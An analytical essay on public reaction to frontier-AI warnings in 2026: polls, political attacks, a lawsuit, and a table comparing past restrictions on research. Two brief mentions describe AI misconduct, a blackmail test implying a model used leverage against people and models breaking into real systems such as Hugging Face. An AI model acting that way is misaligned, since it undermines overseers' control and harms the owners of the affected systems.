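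The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September; 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said it was too slow. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said "too fast". About half of respondents thought it highly important for the government to promote innovation, so they were not simply hostile to the technology.

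These polls came after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay, so they can't show alone what the warnings changed. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is more useful because it repeats earlier questions, which allows comparison over time. In October, 66% of respondents wanted more regulation of AI, up six points from December 2025. Navigator is a progressive polling project, but partisanship can't explain much of the result, since 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation. So did 62% of frequent AI users.

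Before Mythos, the Hugging Face break-in and the calls to slow down, 60% of Americans already wanted more regulation. That share then rose by six points, which is a small change given those events. Even if the warnings caused the whole increase, most of the support predated them.

The warnings may have done more to make people care about the issue. Navigator also asks people to choose five priorities for the president and Congress. The share choosing AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. Ten of those 14 points came after the August poll, although the Hugging Face break-in had been public since July, which suggests that the break-in alone raised the issue's importance less than the events of September did. But September also brought new incident reports, Trump's attacks on the people giving warnings, and an election campaign in which data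 centres were an issue. AI still ranked far below inflation, which 61% chose.

An older series of polls is just as hard to interpret. The Pew Research Center has regularly asked Americans whether they are more concerned or more excited about AI. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. The pause letter and the extinction statement both came out in that period, but ChatGPT also became popular then, and people could see for themselves what AI could do. The share was still about 50% in mid-2025, shortly after Anthropic published the blackmail test.

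Americans seem to care about as much about protecting jobs as about keeping control of AI. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, quote Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whose main concern is that self-driving trucks will take his job. In Navigator's poll, 44% put safety and security among their top two concerns and 35% chose the economy, but the safety category included scams and cyberattacks as well as threats to humanity, so the 44% figure overstates fear of extinction. In message experiments, messages about jobs mobilised people more than messages about catastrophe.

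Opposition to data centres has had the most tangible effects. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks it, estimated in 2025 that local opposition had blocked or delayed American projects worth $64 billion. A shortage of data centres could eventually slow frontier research, because training needs a lot of computing power. But these disputes are about local nuisances and did not begin with warnings about rogue AI.

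Warnings are harder to separate from incidents, since companies disclosed many of the incidents themselves and Amodei used one as an argument for slowing down. The polls can't be used to assign a percentage to each cause, but they suggest that most support for regulation came before the warnings of 2026, and that the warnings and incidents together explain much of the recent rise in the importance of regulation.

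### Attacks on the people who warn

Two days after Amodei's essay, Trump posted that the idea of AI taking over the world or destroying humanity was "a HOAX" and alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and argued that limits would help China. Basu (2026) notes in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump also accused Democrats of stoking panic and compared the warnings to the investigation of his links with Russia. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, took a call from Trump on stage that day and agreed that there was too much alarm.

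David Sacks had already blamed fears about AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. He and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the September alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the elections. He also suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation, according to Hallas's *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (2026).

This hostility made restrictions less likely, at least in the short run. In January Amodei had blamed a similar reaction on the least sensible of the people who warned about AI in 2023 and 2024, but this time the president was attacking the heads of leading companies. Trump had opposed regulation long before September, so the warnings did not create his position. They may have moved him slightly, since he signed the accord two weeks after calling the danger a hoax. Most Americans, 67%, disapproved of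 how he was handling AI.

Critics outside the administration suspect that the companies' warnings are marketing. Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, accepts that the risks can be real. But in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), he argues that warnings of extinction still advertise the product, because they imply that a technology powerful enough to wipe out civilisation can also handle everyday tasks like answering emails. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them a reason to make their models sound powerful.

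In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander answers that a plot would have to involve too many people outside the companies. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. Amodei was already debating the danger in October 2013, when he had no job in technology. Alexander adds that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". Trump had raised a similar objection when he asked when business leaders had ever sought rules that could bankrupt them, but he took it as a reason to distrust them.

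This evidence of sincerity does little to weaken Serazio's argument, which concerns the effect of the warnings rather than the motives behind them. The financial evidence is mixed. Shares slipped on the Monday after Amodei's essay because investors expected less demand for chips and data centres, but two weeks later Anthropic was still heading for a valuation of more than $2 trillion.

Others say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that armed forces already use AI systems to kill people. The headline experiments by Hoes and Gilardi count against the idea that the public forgets such harms when it reads about catastrophe. The experiments didn't test politicians, who don't have time to address all their concerns.

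Amodei's plan gives some support to Sacks's earlier accusation of regulatory capture, that Anthropic wants rules its rivals would struggle to meet. Amodei wants leading companies to be able to coordinate their pace without breaking competition law, which he writes would let them do safety work without giving up their commercial advantage. Such an agreement could also protect them from competitors.

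The charge of trying to exclude rivals fits Anthropic's draft bill less well. The bill would make it hard for the government to block anyone's model, and not even the evaluators would need a licence, whereas a company with that aim would probably want strict licensing. Overriding state laws would spare Anthropic and its rivals the same trouble. The experts interviewed by the Associated Press made the narrower accusation that the companies want to write the rules for their own supervision, and the draft is reasonable evidence for that.

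### The lawsuit that quotes the warnings

On 12 November 2026, nonprofits including the consumer group Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

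If the plaintiffs win, a court will have used developers' words to impose the kind of halt that Amodei calls undesirable. That would be much stronger evidence that disclosure leads to restrictions than anything Congress has done. But the plaintiffs face serious obstacles. Since 2004, private plaintiffs suing under California's unfair competition law have had to show that they lost money or property, and a predicted catastrophe isn't such a loss. A judge would also have to accept that stopping an entire field of research is a suitable remedy for an unfair business practice. The case was still at an early stage in December.

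Executives could say less about AI's hazards in essays and interviews, but they have less freedom in documents for investors. Anthropic warned in its leaked share prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". US securities law requires a company that sells shares to the public to disclose the main risks of investing in it, so shareholders could sue a company for leaving out a danger that its chief executive takes seriously.

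## Which conditions made the difference

It is too early to know how governments will finally respond to the AI warnings, so the table below compares nine of the earlier disputes. Seven columns list conditions that might explain each outcome, and the last gives the restriction on research.

"Trust already lost" means many people distrusted the relevant regulators before the dispute began. Opponents have leverage if they can reach someone with the power to stop the work, such as a city council, a supermarket chain or a funder. A hazard is separable if a rule could forbid the dangerous part of a field and leave the rest alone. Several entries are debatable.

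| Case | Early disclosure | Trust already lost | Visible benefits | Opponents with leverage | Separable hazard | Remedy offered | Evidence that could relax the rules | Restriction on research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Yes | Partly, after Watergate | No | Yes, a city council | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two types of experiment for seven months, then safety rules for most US work, mostly gone by 1982 |
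| GM crops in Europe | No | Yes | No | Yes, supermarkets and EU governments | No | No | Partly | No new crop approvals from 1998 to 2004, and far fewer field trials |
| Nanotechnology | Yes | In Europe | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | None |
| Synthetic biology | Yes | In Europe | Few | Only over products | Yes | Yes | Never needed | None on the field as a whole |
| Pathogen research | In 2011 | By 2025 | No | Yes, funders | Yes | Partly | Little | Some flu work for a year from 2012, some virus work from 2014 to 2017, a wider US suspension from 2025 |
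| Mirror life | Yes | Partly, after COVID-19 | No | No | Disputed | Yes | Little | Some funders refuse work towards a mirror microbe, with no end date |
| Embryo editing | Yes | No | Few | Yes, in Congress | Yes | Yes | Partly | US clinical trials since December 2015 |
| Gene drives | Yes | In Burkina Faso | Partly | In Burkina Faso | Yes | Yes | Yes | One project, since August 2025 |
| Gene therapy | No | No | Partly | No | Yes | No | Yes | One institute's trials from 2000, and 27 other US trials for a time in 2003 |

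A condition is not sufficient for a restriction if a field had the condition and no restriction followed, and it is not necessary if a restriction followed in a field that lacked it. One such field is enough to show either, provided the entries are right.

A condition that fails the tests for necessity and sufficiency may still contribute to restriction. Many smokers never get lung cancer and some non-smokers do, yet smoking causes most cases. The tests can refute a claim that disclosure always leads to restriction, or that only disclosure does, but they can't show that disclosure never contributes.

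### Disclosure

Insiders gave early warnings in seven of the nine fields. No restriction on research followed in nanotechnology or in synthetic biology as a whole, so disclosure is not enough to bring about restrictions. Gene drives are nearly a third counterexample, because the only project a government stopped used mosquitoes without a gene drive.

Restrictions can also come without disclosure. GM companies gave Europeans no public warning and received no new approvals for more than five years. Regulators halted the Pennsylvania gene therapy trials partly because the researchers had reported problems late.

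If gene drives count as unrestricted, restrictions followed in four of the seven fields with early disclosure and in both of the fields without it. This is very weak evidence that early disclosure helps a field avoid restrictions. If six of the nine fields were restricted at random, both fields without early disclosure would be among them about 42% of the time (6/9 × 5/8). Gene therapy is also in the table only because a patient died. A field whose developers disclosed nothing and had no accident would not have attracted enough attention to be included.

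The content of the four restrictions is more informative than their number, because they differed in how closely they followed scientists' requests. The funders who turned away from mirror life did what scientists had asked. Congress blocked the embryo-editing trials that scientists opposed, but it also blocked mitochondrial replacement, which they had not objected to. Scientists had requested most of the limits on recombinant DNA, but Harvard and MIT had not sought the Cambridge moratorium, although some of their own biologists opposed the research. Pathogen research is the worst precedent of the four for developers, because the flu researchers adopted their 2012 pause under pressure. The longer pauses that began in 2014 and 2025 had other triggers.

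The restrictions that disclosure could plausibly have caused affected two universities for seven months, one fertility technique in one country, and flu research for perhaps a year. Each mattered a good deal to the people affected, but the broadest restriction in the table, on GM crops in Europe, did not follow a disclosure.

### Prior loss of trust

The argument that public trust was the main condition rests on GM crops. British ministers had assured people that beef was safe, but BSE proved them wrong, and unlabelled GM soya arrived months later. In *What Does the History of Technology Regulation Teach Us about Nano Oversight?*, Marchant, Sylvester and Abbott call the importance of public trust the most widely accepted lesson from past technologies.

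Lost trust was not sufficient, though, because the next technologies to reach Europe did not meet the same reception as GM food. Nanotechnology arrived within a few years of the GM dispute and faced the same public and many of the same regulators. *Frames and comparators* (Torgersen and Schmidt, 2013) reports that the European Commission spent €3.5 billion on it through a single research programme, and that critics failed to mobilise many people apart from occasional demonstrations, mostly in France. When synthetic biology followed, the sociologist Nikolas Rose described a perceived lack of trust in science, experts, politicians and regulators, which he linked to GM food, BSE and the MMR vaccine (*Synthetic Biology*, 2009). European governments still did not halt the research.

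The trust explanation might still hold despite these counterexamples. Rose was describing a perception, and he added that policymakers believed they were acting in a climate of anxiety. Perhaps the public's trust had recovered from BSE by then and officials had not noticed, which would be another case of the fear of public fear. If so, the European entries for nanotechnology and synthetic biology should be "no", and they would no longer be counterexamples. The surveys in earlier sections don't settle this, because they asked mostly about the technologies and seldom about the regulators.

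The evidence is firmer that restrictions do not require a prior loss of trust. No scandal at the FDA preceded the clause on embryo editing. In gene therapy, regulators lost confidence in the Pennsylvania team because of what they found after Jesse Gelsinger's death, so the distrust arose during the crisis. Recombinant DNA is harder to classify because Watergate had damaged trust in the US government generally, but NIH had not misled anyone about laboratory safety.

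Marchant and colleagues give several examples of incidents that undermined trust, including StarLink maize and Gelsinger's death. Neither led to a restriction on a whole field. American farmers planted more GM maize after StarLink, and gene therapy trials continued outside Pennsylvania. BSE differed from both because officials had repeatedly given a false assurance. Losing trust this way may be more dangerous, since people then discount the next assurance too, but the table contains only one clear example.

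### The other five conditions

Opponents' leverage fits the outcomes better than any other column in the table. After insiders warned of hazards, developers faced some restriction they had not freely chosen wherever opponents could influence a city council, a funder or a congressional committee, but not where they had no such route, as in nanotechnology and mirror life. Gene therapy is the exception, because the FDA acted without any campaign.

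The close fit is suspect because leverage is easiest to recognise after someone has used it. Nobody studying molecular biology in 1975 would have listed the Cambridge city council among its regulators. Cambridge later considered an ordinance on nanomaterials, so nanotechnology's critics had a source of leverage that they failed to use. Kuzma (2022) explains the history of American rules on GM crops partly through "focusing events", which suddenly draw attention to an issue, and "scope expansion", in which new participants join a dispute. On that view, opponents can gain leverage during a dispute, and an empty entry in the table could have been filled if events had gone differently.

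Public pressure over products may also fail to affect laboratory research. *Exploring Political Views on Synthetic Biology in the Netherlands* recounts that campaigners petitioned against synthetic biology in "natural" goods in 2014, after the Belgian company Ecover announced a soap containing oil from engineered algae. A soap maker that sells to environmentalists is easier to embarrass than a university laboratory with a government grant, and research on engineered algae could continue without Ecover.

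Visible benefits probably help a technology avoid restriction, but their absence is not enough to cause one. In *Evaluating Oversight Systems for Emerging Technologies*, Kuzma, Najmaie and Larson point out that Americans were mostly unaware of the first GM crops or fairly neutral about them. They use this to challenge the common belief that people rejected GM crops because the first ones offered consumers nothing. People can also like a technology that they think could be harmful. In *Image of Synthetic Biology and Nanotechnology*, Ineichen, Biller-Andorno and Deplazes-Zemp (2017) found that students at two Swiss universities had their most positive associations with nanotechnology and their least favourable with agricultural biotechnology, even though they thought nanotechnology had a high potential for harm.

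Being able to separate the hazard from the rest of a field seems to affect how broad a restriction is more than whether one is imposed. In most of the restricted fields, the dangerous part could be identified, such as heritable edits or a short list of virus experiments, and the restriction covered little else. European objections to GM crops, by contrast, were about choice, purpose and corporate power, and these problems weren't confined to any subset of crops. But a clearly defined hazard also makes a restriction easy to write. The 2025 order on pathogen research, for example, borrowed much of its wording from the scientists' own list.

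Developers help decide where to draw the line between a hazard and the rest of the research. *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (Sundaram, 2023) quotes the historian Charles Weiner, who said that scientists had defined recombinant DNA as "a technical problem to be solved by technical means". The hazard was separable at Asilomar partly because the organisers had kept biological weapons and gene therapy off the agenda.

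The effect of offering a remedy is almost impossible to separate from the effect of warning early, because the people who warned early usually proposed a remedy. The columns for the two conditions agree in seven of the table's nine rows. Ron Fouchier's 2011 announcement comes nearest to a warning without a remedy, since he described a very dangerous virus and wanted to publish how he had made it. The unusually bitter dispute that followed is consistent with the idea that a remedy calms people, but the virus would have alarmed security experts whatever he had proposed.

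Evidence led NIH to relax its rules on recombinant DNA because the danger could be tested and the agency could revise its own guidelines. Evidence had less effect on GM crops, since feeding studies can't resolve complaints about labelling, and approvals resumed only after the EU passed new labelling rules. Marchant and colleagues recommend laws that expire or require periodic review, so that rules can change as the science does. This may not be reliable, though, since Congress keeps renewing the clause on embryo editing.

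Oversight can also last long after the restrictions ease. Kahn and Mastroianni, in *Sunset on the RAC*, describe more than 40 years of special national review of gene therapy by the committee that grew out of Paul Berg's 1974 letter. The heads of NIH and the FDA eventually judged the review unnecessary. For most of those years it allowed research to proceed, so counting the whole period as a restriction would greatly exaggerate how much the letter restricted research.

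### The limits of nine cases

Seven yes-or-no conditions can combine in 128 ways, and nine cases can cover at most nine of them, so many explanations fit the table equally well. For example, the table can't rule out that food is the decisive factor, because GM crops were the only case about food and had the broadest restriction.

The entries also depend on judgments made in hindsight. Anyone who knows that the European dispute over GM crops ended badly will naturally call the hazard inseparable. A careful American in 1996 might have called it separable, because US regulators were already treating insect-resistant maize and weedkiller-resistant soya as different products with different risks.

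The conclusions also depend on how the cases are divided into rows. The pathogen research row combines three disputes with different causes, and the row for GM crops in Europe leaves out the United States, where the same companies disclosed as little but were not restricted. *Nanotechnology, Risk, and Oversight* (Kuzma and Priest, 2010) compared biotechnology with nanotechnology both as whole fields and through their uses in food and farming, and found value in both approaches. If the table listed products, Zeneca's labelled tomato paste and unlabelled soya would have separate rows, and labelling would look more important.

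Several of the nine cases in the table also share people, institutions and memories, so they are not all independent tests. The table is most useful for refuting sweeping claims, since that takes only one sound counterexample. It can't show how likely the next warning is to lead to a restriction.

### Published comparisons

Researchers have compared these technologies before, usually to ask how governments should oversee a new one. They disagree about several of the cases.

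In 2006 the philosopher Ronald Sandler and the political scientist W. D. Kay argued that comparing nanotechnology with GM crops overstated the chance of a backlash. They also thought the comparison gave people the wrong reason for consulting the public, because it made consultation look like a way to prevent opposition. Sandler later added that food is unusually exposed to opposition because people care about whether it is natural, whereas they already think of fields such as electronics as artificial. The public reaction to nanotechnology stayed calm, which fits the prediction.

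Andrew Maynard, a specialist in the risks of new technologies, and Sean Dudley draw a different lesson from the public calm over nanotechnology. In The Conversation's *Navigating the risks and benefits of AI*, they call efforts to involve many kinds of people "pivotal" to the technology's responsible development, and they fault AI policy for relying on company heads and technical experts. Torgersen and Schmidt consider it speculative whether these efforts explain the lack of open conflict, and unclear whether they influenced the technology. Torgersen and Schmidt have the better evidence on public calm, since so few people took part. Maynard and Dudley could still be right that consultation improved the research.

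Torgersen and Schmidt's own theory is that the debate about a new technology follows the debate about whichever older one people compare it with. Synthetic biology looks like a source of conflict when compared with GM crops, like progress that needs protecting when compared with nanotechnology, and like a supply of clever gadgets when compared with computing. They also point out that controversy is what draws most people into a debate, so an organiser can't start an open debate and avoid controversy.

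Marchant and colleagues worry instead that governments will regulate a technology because of its name. They object that the EU applies strict GM rules to a crop engineered to resist weedkiller, but not to a crop given the same trait by exposing seeds to chemicals or radiation. They interpret the Magic Nano scare the same way, because concern about the injuries faded once nanoparticles were no longer blamed. The scare is good evidence of a double standard in the press, but poor evidence that a double standard leads to restrictions, because no restrictions followed.

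They admit that this lesson may conflict with their emphasis on trust, since the public may want rules that the relative risks don't justify. Kuzma and colleagues address this problem by judging oversight on more than risk. Their 28 criteria, which experts chose from an initial list of 66, include public confidence, health, the environment and the fair distribution of benefits. By these criteria, a labelling rule could be worthwhile even for perfectly safe food, because it lets people choose.

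Analyses that draw lessons for AI from Asilomar disagree about it. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) presents it as a success for a scientific community that agreed on norms and designed its own guidelines. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, treats the scientists' self-policing as a small part of a longer public negotiation in Cambridge, Madison, San Diego and other cities. It credits that negotiation with the trust that let biotechnology companies flourish in Cambridge. The two accounts describe different stages. Scientists wrote the national guidelines largely by themselves, and residents then decided whether to accept them, so a developer who copied only Asilomar would be unprepared for local negotiations.

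The nuclear comparison is the most contested. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics object that AI has uses throughout the economy, that private companies lead its development and that experts dispute its risks. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that an analogy can still show what won't work, supply useful concepts and make ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) argues that the comparison inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. Both views could be right, because the comparison may help researchers think and still mislead politicians who want a model to copy.

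### Placing frontier AI in the table

AI developers meet the first condition. Their warnings in 2019 and 2023 were early disclosures, but by late 2026 models had broken into real systems and the danger had become a national political issue. AI therefore resembled recombinant DNA research in 1974 at first, but has since moved closer to pathogen research in 2014, when warnings and accidents had become hard to separate.

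Trust is harder to judge, because the United States has no established AI regulator that people could have lost faith in. Most Americans distrust the companies' efforts to prevent harm and disapprove of how President Trump has handled the issue. Official assurances about AI have not yet collapsed the way British ministers' assurances about beef did. But Trump has called the danger a hoax, and if AI did cause a disaster, that statement would resemble those assurances. The developers could not be accused of having hidden the danger, but a public that felt deceived might not distinguish between them and Trump.

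More than a billion people use AI, so its benefits are far more visible than those of any technology in the table were at a comparable stage. In Torgersen and Schmidt's terms, most users know it as a gadget, even though its makers have compared the danger to that of nuclear war. This makes a ban on existing products unlikely, but it protects research on future models less, because people can keep the chatbot they have while training of new models stops. Frequent users also support regulation about as much as everyone else, and many people expect to lose their jobs to AI.

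Funders imposed or enforced the limits on recombinant DNA, pathogen research and mirror life, three of the six restricted fields. NIH could control recombinant DNA research in 1976 because it paid for nearly all of it. Private investors pay for frontier AI and want it to continue, so opponents have to turn to local governments, which can refuse permission for data centres, to courts, which can issue orders, or to Congress, which can pass laws. Such control can be patchy. American judges largely kept the polygraph, or lie detector, out of courtrooms, but by 1983 US employers outside the federal government were using it more than a million times a year to screen applicants, according to Issues in Science and Technology.

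Developers disagree most about whether the hazardous part of AI research can be separated from the rest. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) points out that a model that helps to design drugs may also help someone to make a new pathogen, and that it spreads easily once its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public. Biologists could forbid a particular experiment, but AI developers usually train one system for every purpose. Dario Amodei nevertheless wants to single out AI that improves itself. Yann LeCun wants regulators to leave research alone and look at how people use the products. The Sanders bill would cover superintelligence and its precursors, which could include systems already on sale, while California's vetoed bill used the cost of training to determine which models it covered.

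A line may still be possible despite such disagreement. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* points out that the boundary between peaceful and dangerous nuclear technology seems obvious now but resulted from long political and technical negotiation. States adopted the controls they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable ones. The biologists arguing about mirror ribosomes are at a similar stage, but they at least agree to give up mirror bacteria. There is nothing equivalent that all AI developers would give up.

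AI developers also propose less uniform remedies than Berg did. Amodei wants to slow development, Jacob Coxon called for a pause, and other researchers want neither. The two groups of scientists who warned about embryo editing also disagreed, but both opposed making edited babies, and Congress acted on that shared point. OpenAI and Anthropic both support giving outside evaluators access and reporting incidents. If lawmakers again act on the points of agreement, the result will be mostly oversight, with little direct restriction on research.

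Regulators may be slower to relax any rules on AI in response to evidence of safety. The standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was much the same in 1980 as in 1974, so every harmless experiment added to the case for easing the guidelines. A new AI model can have abilities its predecessor lacked, so a year of safe use of one model is weak evidence that the next will be safe. Regulators could judge each model separately, as the FDA did with suspended gene therapy trials when it let them resume. That would avoid a permanent general limit, but developers would have to make their case again for every release.

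Rivalry between states hinders both national restrictions and international agreements. In the 1970s, few biologists had a reason to move abroad, because other industrialised countries had similar rules. But American opponents of AI limits argue that China would gain from them, which makes a broad restriction harder to pass. According to research Hatz describes, the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under international control, as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Chinese officials might see a pacing agreement led by American companies in the same way.

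Rivalry can also produce restrictions without public alarm. After the Second World War, the US government made whole categories of nuclear research secret by default and kept private companies out of nuclear power until 1954. It did so to keep an advantage over other countries, and physicists who wanted openness had little success. Withholding research can also alert rivals. According to Issues in Science and Technology, when American physicists stopped publishing on nuclear fission, Soviet scientists noticed the gap in the journals and took it as confirmation that a bomb was possible.
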